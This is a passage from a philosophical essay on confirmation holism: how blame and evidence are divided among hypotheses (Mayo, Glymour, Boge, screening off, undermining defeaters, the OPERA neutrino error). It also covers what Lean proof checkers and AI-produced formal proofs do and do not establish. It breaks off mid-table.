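Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, doubts that any of this solves the problem. She compares it to a homework exercise in which one takes a case where scientists blamed the auxiliary and finds priors and likelihoods that produce that answer. If scientists held the same beliefs with H and A exchanged, they would blame the theory, and that would be equally consistent with Bayes's theorem. Duhem said that a physicist who blames one proposition is relying on confidence in the others. Mayo thinks that putting a number on this confidence does nothing to justify it. Sober likewise objects that if the probabilities are only someone's degrees of belief, they give nobody else a reason to assign the blame the same way.

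Dorling can partly answer this, because the last row of his table shows that exchanging the priors isn't enough to move the blame. A critic also has to claim that rival theories could have explained the moon's motion, and people can debate that claim by examining the rivals. Laplace's calculations about the speed of gravity are evidence on this question, not just an expression of confidence. But it is much harder to defend a figure for rivals that nobody had thought of. Mayo points out that a prior of 0.9 for Newton's theory leaves only 0.1 for all the alternatives together, including the unknown ones.

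She also thinks that the calculation supports too strong a conclusion. The failed prediction and the lukewarm evidence for A seem to leave open the possibility that A is false without giving good reason to think so, yet Dorling's scientist ends up 99.7% sure that something disturbs the Earth's rotation. Part of the trouble is that the example has only one auxiliary. If it also included, say, the accuracy of the old eclipse records that astronomers used, the blame would have to be divided among more hypotheses.

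Mayo proposes testing the auxiliaries separately instead. A claim passes a *severe* test if it would very probably have failed that test had it been false. In her view, scientists should blame H only after A has passed such a test, and blame A only after the claim that A is false has passed one. Until then they can leave the blame unassigned, which they can't do if they update by Bayes's theorem.

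Her example is the eclipse of 1919, when astronomers measured how much the sun bends starlight. One set of results disagreed with Einstein's prediction, and Arthur Eddington blamed a distorted mirror. Eddington believed in Einstein's theory, which made supporters of Newton suspicious. But the argument that mattered was an analysis of the data showing that the mirror was at fault, which people could check whatever they thought of Einstein's theory.

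The disagreement is clearest in the second row of Dorling's table. If careful research on the tides had raised the probability of A to 0.99 before anyone corrected Laplace, the failed prediction would still have lowered it to 0.165. A Bayesian accepts this because it is still more likely that A is false than that a rival theory that explains the moon's motion is true. Mayo objects to letting opinions about Newton decide a question about tides. The Bayesian seems right that evidence about Newton's rivals is relevant. But Mayo's advice is better for someone who has to settle the matter, because a direct study of the tides would convince people who disagree about Newton.

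It also suits a judge who works through a tree, since each auxiliary gets its own investigation. It works only if A can be investigated without assuming H, and Mayo doesn't claim that scientists will always find a way to do that.

### Likelihoods without priors

Sober shows that we can sometimes do without priors altogether. In his example, Newman takes a tuberculosis test, but nobody knows whether the kit came from a company in Madison or one in Middleton. The Madison kit gives a positive result for 997 out of 1,000 people who have the disease and 2 out of 1,000 who don't. For the Middleton kit, the figures are 990 and 5.

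Newman's positive result strongly favours the hypothesis that he has tuberculosis, whether the test kit came from Madison or Middleton. With a Madison kit, the result is about 500 times as probable if he has the disease as if he doesn't, and with a Middleton kit, 198 times. The result is very weak evidence about where the kit came from. If he has the disease, it favours Madison by 997 to 990, and if he doesn't, it favours Middleton by 5 to 2. Sober concludes that holism is false if it means that evidence can never affect a hypothesis differently from an auxiliary assumption.

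This works because all four combinations of disease and kit give the result a definite probability, which the companies estimated by testing people whose condition they knew. "Newton's theory is false" gives no definite probability to anything, because it could be false in so many ways. The method also compares only the alternatives on the list. It can't be used to work out the probability that Newman is ill, since that depends on how common tuberculosis is among people like him.

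### Glymour's bootstrapping

Clark Glymour, a philosopher of science, wanted to explain, without using degrees of belief, how evidence can single out one part of a theory. In *Why I Am Not a Bayesian* (1980), he observes that Copernicus, Newton, Kepler and Einstein did not give probabilistic arguments for their theories. He accepts that probability matters where the reasoning is openly statistical, but thinks Bayesian accounts of other cases explain little because they depend on priors that Bayesian philosophers supply.

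In his own account, *bootstrapping*, scientists use some hypotheses of a theory to deduce an instance of another from the evidence. Take a theory of electric circuits with two hypotheses: the voltage across a wire equals the current times the resistance, and the resistance of a given wire stays the same. Voltmeters and ammeters don't measure resistance directly, but scientists can use the first hypothesis to calculate it from their readings. If 6 volts produce 2 amps, the resistance is 3 ohms. If 12 volts then produce 4 amps in the same wire, the resistance is 3 ohms again, which is an instance of the second hypothesis.

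The test could have failed, so it is not circular. A current of 3 amps the second time would have given 4 ohms. Glymour's definition, which *Bootstrapping in Un-Natural Sciences* (2023) quotes, requires that the deduction not guarantee an instance of the hypothesis whatever the evidence turns out to be. Calculating 3 ohms from the first reading alone and then checking that 6 equals 2 times 3 would not test the hypothesis.

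Glymour had trouble stating the idea precisely. *Bootstrap Confirmation Made Quantitative* recounts that he originally let a hypothesis help to test itself, and gave this up after several philosophers criticised it. According to Żytkow (1986), David Christensen found cases that met the 1980 definition even though the evidence seemed irrelevant to the hypothesis, and Glymour added a condition to exclude them. The revised definition also excludes some confirmations that seem perfectly good. Christensen's *The Irrelevance of Bootstrapping* (1990) quotes Glymour's response that this is "unfortunate but tolerable", because it is better for a theory of confirmation to be too narrow than too gullible. Rosenkrantz, who reconstructs the argument in Bayesian terms, finds it ironic that Glymour accused Bayesians of being too permissive, because the Bayesian reconstruction is stricter than the instance-based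 version.

Whatever the right definition is, the method describes something scientists do, and it shows that they can test parts of a theory even when they use that theory to interpret the evidence. But the support it gives is always relative to the rest of the theory. The readings from the wire support constant resistance only if voltage is current times resistance. If the second reading had given 4 ohms, the wire might have warmed up and changed its resistance, or the law relating voltage and current might be wrong. Finding out which would take another test that relied on different assumptions. A judge who accepts an answer reached in this way needs to know which other claims the answer depends on.

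### Can one weak part hold back the whole?

Mayo's separate tests work on auxiliaries, which scientists can often detach from the theory and use elsewhere. The tests help less with claims that a hypothesis itself implies. In a 2025 *Synthese* paper, Boge concentrates on such claims and uses them to argue against scientific realism, the view that the success of our best theories is a reason to believe their claims about the world, including those about things nobody can observe.

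If H implies a claim C, H can never be more probable than C. In one of Boge's examples, C starts with a probability of 0.4 and H with a lower one, say 0.3. The evidence raises H's probability to 0.4 but leaves C's unchanged. Further evidence can then raise H's probability only if it also raises C's.

To turn this into a problem for realism, Boge adds three premises:

1. The parts of a general scientific hypothesis gain support only through support for the whole.
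2. Support for the whole reaches a part only if the evidence doesn't support, at least equally, some rival hypothesis that lacks that part.
3. Typically, there is such a rival.

It follows that evidence typically can't raise a general hypothesis above the prior of its least probable unsupported part. (Boge counts only relevant parts. Otherwise "H or not E" would be an unsupported part of every hypothesis, since H implies it and E never raises its probability.)

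To support the first premise, Boge argues that the claim that electromagnetic fields exist predicts no measurement without an account of how the fields behave. Maxwell's equations also predict no measurement without some account of what they describe. Plate tectonics is similar. The matching coastlines of the continents and the pattern of earthquakes are evidence for rigid plates only because the theory also says that the plates move.

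Boge supports the third premise with examples from history. The evidence for classical fields supported their quantum successors at least as well, and some experiments that seemed to support phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released, supported oxygen just as much.

A realist can point out that the premise about parts applies only to very general hypotheses. Boge accepts that observation can directly support a narrow one, such as the hypothesis that magnets of a certain kind attract or repel each other depending on which way they face. The cap also matters only if the part starts out improbable, since a part with a prior of 0.99 imposes almost no limit.

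The premise about rivals is the weakest. Suppose that H and a rival each have a prior of 0.2, that other hypotheses share the remaining 0.6, and that C is true only if H is. The evidence rules out all the others and fits H and the rival equally well. Both rise to 0.5, and so does C, even though the rival lacks C and gains as much as H. So the premise is false as a claim about probabilities. Boge says that not every rise in probability counts as confirmation, and one could decide not to call this one confirmation. But the cap is a fact about probabilities, so C's prior of 0.2 no longer limits H once C has risen to 0.5.

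Many realists would answer Boge differently. *Selective realists* believe only the parts of theories that were essential to their success and that later theories kept, as quantum theory kept the form of Maxwell's equations. Boge replies that, on his first premise, those parts can't gain support by themselves, so the selective realist has to treat a part's survival as evidence for it. This evidence is *meta-empirical*, meaning that it concerns the history of research, not fields or plates. Some philosophers, including Richard Dawid, think such evidence can support a theory. Boge is doubtful, and prefers to say that we may accept and use the equations without believing that they are true. A realist who is happy to count survival as evidence can remain a selective realist.

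### What it costs to divide the blame

To calculate separate posterior probabilities for H and A, Dorling needs not only a prior for each but also the likelihood of the evidence under each combination of the two. He gets the prior of each combination only by assuming that H and A are independent. Some of the likelihoods are strange. Sober asks, for example, what the probability is that Uranus has a certain orbit if Newton's theory is false and there are seven planets.

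The number of combinations doubles with every claim, from four for two claims to more than a million for twenty. If the claims are independent, twenty priors are enough to work out the prior of every combination, but independence doesn't simplify the likelihoods in the same way. In practice people assume that most combinations don't matter. Dorling, for example, assumed that if A was false, the probability of E was the same whether or not Newton was right. Such a shortcut may be reasonable, but only someone who knows how the claims interact can tell, and a judge who sees only one claim and the failed prediction doesn't know that.

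The separate verdicts also omit the dependence between H and A, which were independent until the prediction failed. Strevens's formula gave them probabilities of 0.78 and 0.13. Someone who received only these two figures and multiplied them to find the probability that both claims are true would get about 0.10. The correct answer is zero, because the failed prediction showed that they are not both true.

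## When an answer can stand in for the evidence behind it

An answer can be good on its own but misleading when combined with another, as Strevens's two figures are. Probability theory can show when this happens.

### Screening off

Suppose a helper examines some evidence E that bears on a claim H, and passes on a short statement S. S *screens off* E from H when

P(H given S and E) = P(H given S)

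In other words, someone who already has S would not change their mind about H on seeing E.

Statisticians call the same idea a *sufficient statistic*, a summary of the data that keeps everything relevant to the quantity they want to estimate. Say a coin lands heads seven times in ten tosses. If the tosses are independent and the chance of heads is always p, each of the 120 possible sequences with seven heads has probability p⁷(1 − p)³. These sequences are equally probable whatever p is, so the count of heads screens off the full record, and the order adds no information about p. But this depends on the assumptions. If someone may have swapped the coin after the seventh toss, seven heads followed by three tails is a reason to suspect a swap, and the count alone doesn't show that order.

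*Bayesian networks* are diagrams in which an arrow runs from each variable to the ones it directly influences. In the 1980s Judea Pearl and other computer scientists worked out how to read off such a diagram which variables carry information about which others:

- In a chain, A → B → C, A carries information about C only until somebody knows B.
- The same is true of a common cause, A ← B → C.
- With a common effect, A → B ← C, it is the other way round. A and C are unrelated at first and become related when somebody learns B.

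In the dexamethasone trial, the difference in deaths between the groups depends on both whether the drug works and whether chance decided who got it. Once the investigators know the difference, a reason to doubt the randomisation is also a reason to doubt that the drug works. If the enrolment records are relevant to the drug only because they are evidence about the randomisation, a judge who knew for certain that the assignment was random could ignore them.

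A statistician who has read the records won't be certain whether the randomisation worked, but can sum up the records in one number, the *likelihood ratio*. This is the probability of the records if the randomisation worked, divided by their probability if it didn't. If the records bear on everything else only through whether the randomisation worked, nobody else needs more than this number. Passing on a probability is riskier. "80%" might come from a statistician who started at 50% and found evidence worth 4 to 1, or from one who started at 80% and found nothing informative. A judge who can't tell which happened may treat the statistician's prior as evidence.

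One number is no longer enough when there is a second connection. The records might also show how careful the staff were, and careless staff may have miscounted the deaths. The judge then needs to know how probable the records are under each of the four true-or-false combinations of the two claims. Only the ratios between these four probabilities matter, so three numbers are enough, but ten such claims could require 1,023.

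### Two answers that each favour a claim by 4 to 1

A judge wants to know whether a bridge is closed, and starts with even odds. Two helpers each read a different newspaper, and each reports that the evidence favours "closed" by 4 to 1. This figure comes from a source that would say "closed" with 80% probability if the bridge were closed and 20% if it weren't.

If each newspaper sent its own reporter, the judge can multiply the ratios, which gives 16 to 1, or 94%. If both newspapers printed the same agency story, the second report adds nothing and the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%. The judge might also be unsure whether the newspapers had the same source:

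| Chance that the two answers share a source | Odds that the bridge is closed | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 10% | 11.7 to 1 | 92% |
| 50% | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| 100% | 4 to 1 | 80% |

If there is a 50% chance that both newspapers relied on the same agency story, the probability of two "closed" reports is 0.72 if the bridge is closed and 0.12 if it is open, which gives odds of 6 to 1. This is closer to the 4 to 1 for a shared story than to the 16 to 1 for separate reporters, because two wrong reports probably came from one source. When the bridge is open, two separate reporters are both wrong only 4% of the time, while a single agency story misleads both newspapers 20% of the time.

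Neither helper made a mistake. Each answer on its own screens off the article behind it, so a judge who had only that answer would learn nothing more about the bridge by reading the article. But a judge who had both answers would learn something important by reading the articles, which is that they are the same story. So an answer is separable only if it screens off its evidence given everything else the judge will combine it with.

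To combine the answers correctly, the judge should multiply the starting odds by the ratio for the first answer and then by the ratio for the second *given the first*. If both answers rest entirely on the same source, that second ratio is 1. The helpers need only send the name of each source and how much of the ratio comes from it, not the articles themselves. Suppose both answers rest on an agency story worth 2 to 1, and each newspaper also has its own witness worth 2 to 1. The judge can then count the story once and each witness once, for a combined ratio of 8 to 1.

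Multiplying the strengths of two reports can overstate the evidence even when the reports come from separate sources. Suppose that if the bridge isn't closed, it is equally likely to be fully open or down to one lane. Each of two reporters says "closed" with a probability of 80% if it is closed, 40% if one lane is open, and 0% if it is fully open. The probability averages 20% when the bridge isn't closed, so one report favours "closed" by 4 to 1. But the first report rules out a fully open bridge, so the second favours "closed" over "one lane" by only 2 to 1. Together they favour "closed" by 8 to 1, not the 16 to 1 that multiplying 4 by 4 would give.

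The cause is that "not closed" covers two different situations. Johnson (1985) proved a general result about this in *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods*, using assumptions from some earlier work on expert systems. If there are at least three rival hypotheses, and the items of evidence are independent of each other both when a given hypothesis is true and when it is false, then at most one item can change the probability of any given hypothesis. A helper can avoid the problem by reporting how probable the evidence is under each alternative, instead of a single ratio for and against.

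A recipient may also need to know how the helper got the answer. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, imagines that Al and Betty each toss a coin on a stage. In one version, a curtain hides both coins, and someone holds up a sign saying that at least one landed heads. That leaves three equally probable cases, so the chance of two heads is 1/3. In another version, the curtain hides only the right-hand coin, and the viewer sees the left-hand one land heads without knowing whose it is. The chance of two heads is then 1/2, because the hidden coin is still equally likely to be heads or tails.

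Both viewers could truthfully report that Al's coin or Betty's came up heads, and someone who heard only this wouldn't know which figure to use. Yablo uses such cases to argue for a different updating rule, though he grants that a defender of the usual rule could add the circumstances of learning to the evidence. Under either rule, the listener needs more than the report to choose the right figure.

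### Red objects and trick lamps

New information can also change how much an old answer should be trusted. An *undermining defeater* is information that weakens the link between evidence and a conclusion without itself being evidence against the conclusion. In an example from *Problems for Credulism*, by the philosopher James Pryor, Ernie says that a pet called Precious is a bird, which is a reason to think that Precious can fly. Orna disagrees, saying that Precious is a dog. Ursula gives no opinion about Precious but says that Ernie is only guessing, which leaves much less reason to rely on him.

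In *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence*, Gallow describes Sabeen, who is about to look at a cube that is equally likely to be red or green. She is 90% sure that the lighting is normal and gives the other 10% to a trick lamp that can make things look any colour. A coin toss decided the colour and a die roll decided the lighting, so neither is evidence about the other. The cube looks red. If the lighting is normal, the cube is red, and if there is a trick lamp, red and green are still equally likely. Sabeen's probability for red should therefore be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Then she looks up and sees the trick lamp, and her probability should go back to 0.5.

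Now suppose that Sabeen had told a colleague "95% red" and left, and the colleague then noticed the lamp. The colleague can't tell from the figure alone what to do. If it came from a look at the cube, it is now worthless, but if it came from the label on the paint, the lamp doesn't matter.

The standard rules for changing degrees of belief lead to the same difficulty inside one person's head. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for experiences that leave us less than certain. Applied to the cube, it gives the new probability of any claim A as

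new P(A) = P(A given red) × new P(red) + P(A given green) × new P(green)

The rule is *rigid*, because it changes the probabilities of red and green but holds fixed the probability of everything else given each colour. Before Sabeen looks, the probability of a trick lamp is 0.1 whether the cube is red or green, and Jeffrey's rule keeps it at 0.1 in both cases afterwards. When the probability of red rises to 0.95, "red and trick lamp" gets 0.095 and "green and trick lamp" gets 0.005. If she then learns that the lamp is there, her probability for red stays at 0.095 ÷ 0.1 = 0.95.

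David Christensen found the underlying problem in *Confirmational Holism and Bayesian Epistemology* (1992). How much a glance at the cube should affect our beliefs about its colour depends on what we believe about the lighting, but Jeffrey's rule takes the new probability of red as given. Jonathan Weisberg turned this into a general argument in *Commutativity or Holism?* (2009). If two claims are independent, a rigid rule that updates on one of them can't make them dependent. An underminer is typically irrelevant to the claim before the experience and relevant after it, so a rigid rule can't represent that change. In *Updating, Undermining, and Independence* (2015), he extended the argument to Dempster–Shafer theory and ranking theory, two alternatives to ordinary probability.

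Sabeen could update on "the cube looks red" instead of "the cube is red". Gallow accepts that this gives the right probabilities in the lamp case, but says that it "just moves the bump in the carpet", because she may have taken a drug that makes her misjudge how things look to her, and then the same problem arises for "the cube looks red". The change is still often useful in practice, because strange lighting is a more common source of error than drugs that distort introspection, and a colleague who hears that the cube looked red can take the lamp into account.

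Gallow's own solution is to attach caveats to the evidence that experience provides. If the lighting is normal, Sabeen's evidence is that the cube is red, and if there is a trick lamp, she has no evidence about its colour. This differs from learning the single statement "if the lighting is normal, the cube is red", because that statement rules out only a green cube in normal light. Updating on it would raise the probability of a trick lamp from 0.10 to 0.18, even though a red-looking cube gave her no reason to suspect the lamp. Gallow's rule is to update separately under each assumption about the lighting, and then average the results, weighted by the probability of each assumption. The probability that the cube is red is then 0.95 at first and 0.5 once she sees the lamp.

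The simple version of Gallow's rule never changes the probabilities of the background assumptions. Gallow therefore adds a correction for cases where they should change, such as when the lamp makes most things look red and a red-looking cube is a reason to suspect the lamp. A second problem matters more here. When several experiences come with different caveats, the result can depend on the order in which someone takes them into account. To prevent this, Gallow has people keep their original probabilities and all their evidence, including the caveats, and recalculate from the beginning each time. The current probabilities therefore cannot fully replace the evidence, as they can under ordinary conditioning, where a person who has updated can throw the old evidence away.

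Others keep Jeffrey's rule but change the possibilities they apply it to. Miller (2016), in *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning*, argues that an experience can directly set the probabilities of combinations of claims. Sabeen's experience would then set 0.90 for a red cube in normal light, 0 for a green cube in normal light, and 0.05 each for a red and a green cube under the trick lamp. Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, and Lange (2024), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization Permits Undermining*, likewise reply that the problem comes from applying the rule to the wrong set of possibilities.

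According to Miller, Weisberg agrees that richer inputs give the right results, but objects that the updating rule was meant to work out those four numbers from the experience and the background beliefs. Miller answers that no version of the rule ever did this, because the rule starts from probabilities, not experiences. This seems right about Jeffrey's rule, but it leaves a large part of the reasoning without any rule.

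A person who receives the answer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because on all these accounts the four numbers are enough and "95% red" is not. There are many possible underminers, so the list of combinations would soon be unmanageable. But often they all work in the same way, by making the look of the cube worthless as evidence. Sabeen could then say "red if you can trust how it looked, and no evidence if you can't". If her colleague later discovers a lamp or a tinted window, even one Sabeen hadn't thought of, that changes only how likely it is that the look can be trusted.

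### The neutrinos that seemed too fast

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported on neutrinos sent from CERN, near Geneva, to its detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, about 730 kilometres away. The neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with a margin of error of about 10 nanoseconds. If that was correct, they had travelled faster than light, contrary to relativity.

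Physicists could examine many steps of the argument, including the distance, the synchronisation of the clocks, and the statistical matching of more than 15,000 detections to the proton pulses that produced the neutrinos. The matching looked like a weak point because each pulse lasted about 10 microseconds, far longer than the 60 nanoseconds in dispute. That autumn, the team repeated the measurement with pulses of about 3 nanoseconds. Twenty detections gave almost the same result, which suggested that the matching was not at fault.

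The main fault was a loose fibre-optic connection, which delayed the time signal from a GPS receiver to the detector's master clock by about 73 nanoseconds. The analysis allowed for a delay in that link but used an outdated calibration. The team also found a fault in the clock itself, which had a smaller effect in the opposite direction. After they corrected both in 2012, the neutrinos' arrival times were consistent with travel at the speed of light, within the margin of error.

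The loose connection was an undermining defeater. It removed the reason for thinking that neutrinos had travelled faster than light, but it was not evidence about their speed. A reader of the 2011 paper could have checked each step against its premises without error and still not found the problem, because a fault in the equipment had made one of the premises false.

More data didn't help either. The 15,000 detections and the later 20 all relied on the same time signal, so the later ones couldn't provide an independent check on it. Better evidence came from muons, particles produced by cosmic rays, that had passed through both OPERA and a neighbouring detector called LVD. Comparing the two detectors' records showed that OPERA's times had been off by about 73 nanoseconds for several years.

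### Can any fact bear on any other?

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor wrote that scientific confirmation has two features. It is *isotropic*, meaning that any fact we already know may be relevant to a hypothesis. Fodor thought that even botany could in principle constrain astronomy, if we could think of a way to connect them. It is also *Quinean*, meaning that how well a hypothesis is supported depends on properties of the whole belief system, such as its simplicity.

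The OPERA case is a good example of isotropy. Besides the connector, physicists discussed a star whose explosion astronomers saw in 1987, about 168,000 light years away. Its neutrinos reached the Earth within hours of its light, but at the speed OPERA had reported they would have been about four years early. (They had much less energy than CERN's neutrinos, so this didn't settle the matter.)

Fodor concluded that people can't settle what to believe using modules that each consult a restricted store of information. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), he went further and argued that computation, as psychologists usually understood it, responds only to local features of mental representations and so can't explain this kind of reasoning. The same argument seems to count against any procedure made of small steps that each use only a little information.

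Tim Fuller and Richard Samuels reply in *Scientific Inference and Ordinary Cognition* (2014) that Fodor confuses several claims about the holism of scientific inference, and that this undermines what he infers from them about the mind. The objection seems right, because what could affect the support for a hypothesis is different from what anyone has to examine to assess it. Any fact might turn out to matter to the speed of neutrinos, but nearly all don't, and no physicist goes through them all.

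Isotropy mainly makes relevant facts hard to find. The team took months to find the loose connection, and nobody could have said in advance to look there. Once they had found it, though, they could describe its effect on the measurement with a single number, which physicists who had never seen the connector could use. Such a long search is a serious problem for a judge with limited time, but a judge who looked at the whole argument at once would have the same problem.

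Fodor's other feature seems more threatening, because a helper who sees only one part of a belief system can't tell how simple the whole is. But a property of the whole can often be worked out from short reports on its parts. If every town reports its number of residents and the sum of their ages, a statistician can calculate the country's average age, though the towns' averages alone would not be enough. If simplicity means making few assumptions, the judge can get a list of assumptions from each branch of a tree and count the different ones. With only the number of assumptions from each branch, the judge would count shared assumptions more than once, as with the agency story about the bridge. Simplicity in a richer sense may be much harder to work out from reports on the parts, and it has no agreed definition that would let us test this.

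Summaries can also fail when all the evidence has already been collected. Suppose that two investigators each have a list of the people who entered a building on a certain day, taken from a register of 1,000 names, and want to know whether anybody is on both lists. If the first investigator sends the second a summary of fewer than 1,000 yes-or-no digits, at least two possible lists would produce the same message, because there are more possible lists than messages. Some name is on one of those two lists but not the other. If that is the only name on the second investigator's list, the right answer depends on which of the two lists the first investigator has, and the second can't tell from the message.

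So no summary shorter than this will work for every pair of lists. But if the second investigator has only one name, they can ask whether it is on the first investigator's list, and a one-word answer is enough.

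## Proofs, chains of premises and converging evidence

Mathematical proof is the kind of argument best suited to separate small checks. Each step either follows from its premises or doesn't, and later evidence can't make a valid step invalid. Most other arguments have premises that are only probable, and how well separate checks work for them depends a lot on whether the conclusion needs every premise.

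### What a proof checker does

*Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean as a programming language and proof assistant for writing mathematically precise definitions, statements and proofs. Lean is the most popular such language among mathematicians, partly because of Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already checked. In Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2022), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains that Lean translates a proof down to the axioms of mathematics and checks that everything works.

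A program within Lean called the *kernel* checks the proofs. Suppose the library contains the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even, and an author wants to apply it to 6 and 4. The author has to supply a proof that 6 is even, such as the number 3 and a calculation showing that 6 = 3 + 3, and a similar proof for 4. The kernel checks that these prove exactly what the theorem requires, and then accepts that 6 + 4 is even. It has already checked the theorem's proof, so it needs only the theorem's statement.

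This is stepwise checking in its purest form. The theorem can also be used without its proof, because someone who knows the theorem is true gains no further reason to believe that 6 + 4 is even by reading the proof.

Spot checking an ordinary proof is much less reliable. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on unsolved mathematical problems, and withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. A reader who sampled a few steps from each would probably have missed the error. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but these three did not.

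Even Lean's checks can be more local than they look. When the kernel accepts a theorem, a double check mark appears beside it in the editor. Lean's reference manual warns that the mark appears even if the proof relies on an earlier result whose proof is unfinished. A user can mark a gap in a proof with the word "sorry", and Lean then treats the missing result as an axiom. The check mark therefore means that the theorem follows from earlier results, including any that remain unproved. A separate command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly, so a reader can find out whether there are gaps without going through the earlier proofs.

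### What the statement means

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check that the statement matches what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog about Lean, gives an example. By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is at least 3. A straightforward way to write this in Lean lets a, b and c be any natural numbers. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false.

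This mistake is fairly harmless because nobody could prove the false statement. It is worse to write a statement that is too easy to prove. If the author accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the statement would cover no cases, and Lean would accept a one-line proof of it in a file titled "Fermat's Last Theorem".

A Lean expert can spot such errors in two lines of code, but some statements are much longer. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry, and the finite simple ones are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem lists them as several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's staff directed dozens of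 AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

Understanding what those lines prove requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups. Xena reports having met no one by mid-November who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully. According to the post, the best evidence that the statement is right is that the code proves it. If an agent had defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and could not be proved.

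This is a very strong example for holists because the definitions, which nobody has verified one at a time, gain support together from the success of a theorem that uses all of them. But the theorem could also succeed if a faulty definition made the list too generous, for example by letting extra groups count as sporadic. The theorem would then be easier to prove and the kernel would still accept the proof, so only someone who reads the definitions can rule out this kind of error.

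Sometimes the formal statement isn't meant to be the main theorem. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, Xena counts around 38 in which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but someone who heard only that the paper "comes with a Lean proof" could easily think that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

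A formal proof can also establish the right theorem by a different argument from the one on paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish between finding some proof that Lean accepts and translating the written proof faithfully. An AI system that finds a proof Lean accepts may have changed the argument. They show that this happened with OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but it gives a mathematician who wants to reuse the written method very little evidence about whether that method works.

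Axiom's agents departed from the literature too. Most of the problems they found in the published arguments were minor, such as typographical errors and missing hypotheses, but Axiom reports 34 deviations that were more noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found an issue in a published argument for this theorem and that their proof takes a different route. A strict step-by-step check of the old literature would have rejected a proof of a true theorem.

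### Checking the checker

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, produced with the help of AI. It had no gaps, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did nanoda, a separate checker written by a different programmer in a different language. But the disproof was invalid. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check one kind of argument in certain definitions. Nanoda did check those arguments, but it had an unrelated bug, and the proof happened to exploit both bugs.

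Lawrence Paulson, a computer scientist who works on a rival system, took this as a reason to doubt the value of second checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. De Moura, who created Lean, drew the opposite conclusion. The false proof needed two different bugs, and nanoda's programmers had already fixed theirs, so anyone with an up-to-date copy of nanoda had some protection. De Moura seems right about this case, but Paulson's broader observation is a good reason not to expect too much from a second checker.

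Agreement from a third checker, lean4lean, would have added no evidence, because its code for the relevant definitions was ported from the official kernel and so had the same bug.

Lean's developers fixed the bug within hours and have since added more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one whose design has been proved unable to accept a contradiction if ordinary set theory is consistent. The official Lean kernel checked that proof. A fault in the compiler or in the software that runs the checker could still cause errors, so the developers also made a version in another programming language, which is unlikely to share such a fault. The steps of a formal proof form a chain, but people trust the checker because several kinds of evidence indicate that it works.

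### Making errors show up everywhere

A few random checks of an ordinary proof can easily miss one bad step among thousands of good ones. In 1992 Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and several others proved the *PCP theorem*, named for *probabilistically checkable proofs*. By this theorem, an author can rewrite any formal proof, without making it unmanageably longer, so that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen symbols, however long the proof is. The checker always accepts a correct proof rewritten this way. If the claim has no proof of the permitted length, the checker rejects at least half the time, whatever the author has written. After ten independent rounds, the chance of accepting it is less than one in a thousand.

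A simplified version shows where this power comes from. A checker tosses a coin for each step of a 100-step argument to decide whether to put it in a set, then asks whether the set contains an odd number of bad steps. The answer is always no if every step is good, but yes exactly half the time if any step is bad. This is because the checker could toss the coin for one of the bad steps last. Adding that step would switch the count of bad steps between odd and even, and the coin adds it half the time, so the final count is equally likely to be odd or even. If only one step is bad, asking about one random set therefore has a 50% chance of revealing that there is an error, while inspecting one random step has a 1% chance.

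The checker can't ask the author how many bad steps a set contains, so the author writes the proof as 0s and 1s and publishes a huge table recording whether sums of these digits and of their products are odd or even. The checker can calculate from a few entries whether the steps in a random set are consistent. Other random checks make sure that nearly all the entries come from the same proof, because otherwise the author could invent convenient entries. The table for even a short proof would be astronomically long, so the full theorem uses more compact encodings that also turn a small difference in the original into a large difference in the encoded version.

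This method requires an exact rule for what counts as a correct step, because the checks are calculations on symbols. Nobody knows how to rewrite a drug trial report so that one miscounted death shows up on half of its pages. The theorem therefore gives good reason to think that a judge can learn a lot from a few random checks of a suitably encoded formal proof, but it doesn't support sampling the steps of an argument that hasn't been encoded this way.

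### Premises that are only probable

When the steps of an argument are uncertain, even a judge who checks all of them can go wrong. If a conclusion needs 100 steps, and each has a 99% chance of being right whatever happens with the others, the chance that they are all right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The table shows how quickly small doubts add up:

| Chance that each step is right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
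|---|---|---|---|
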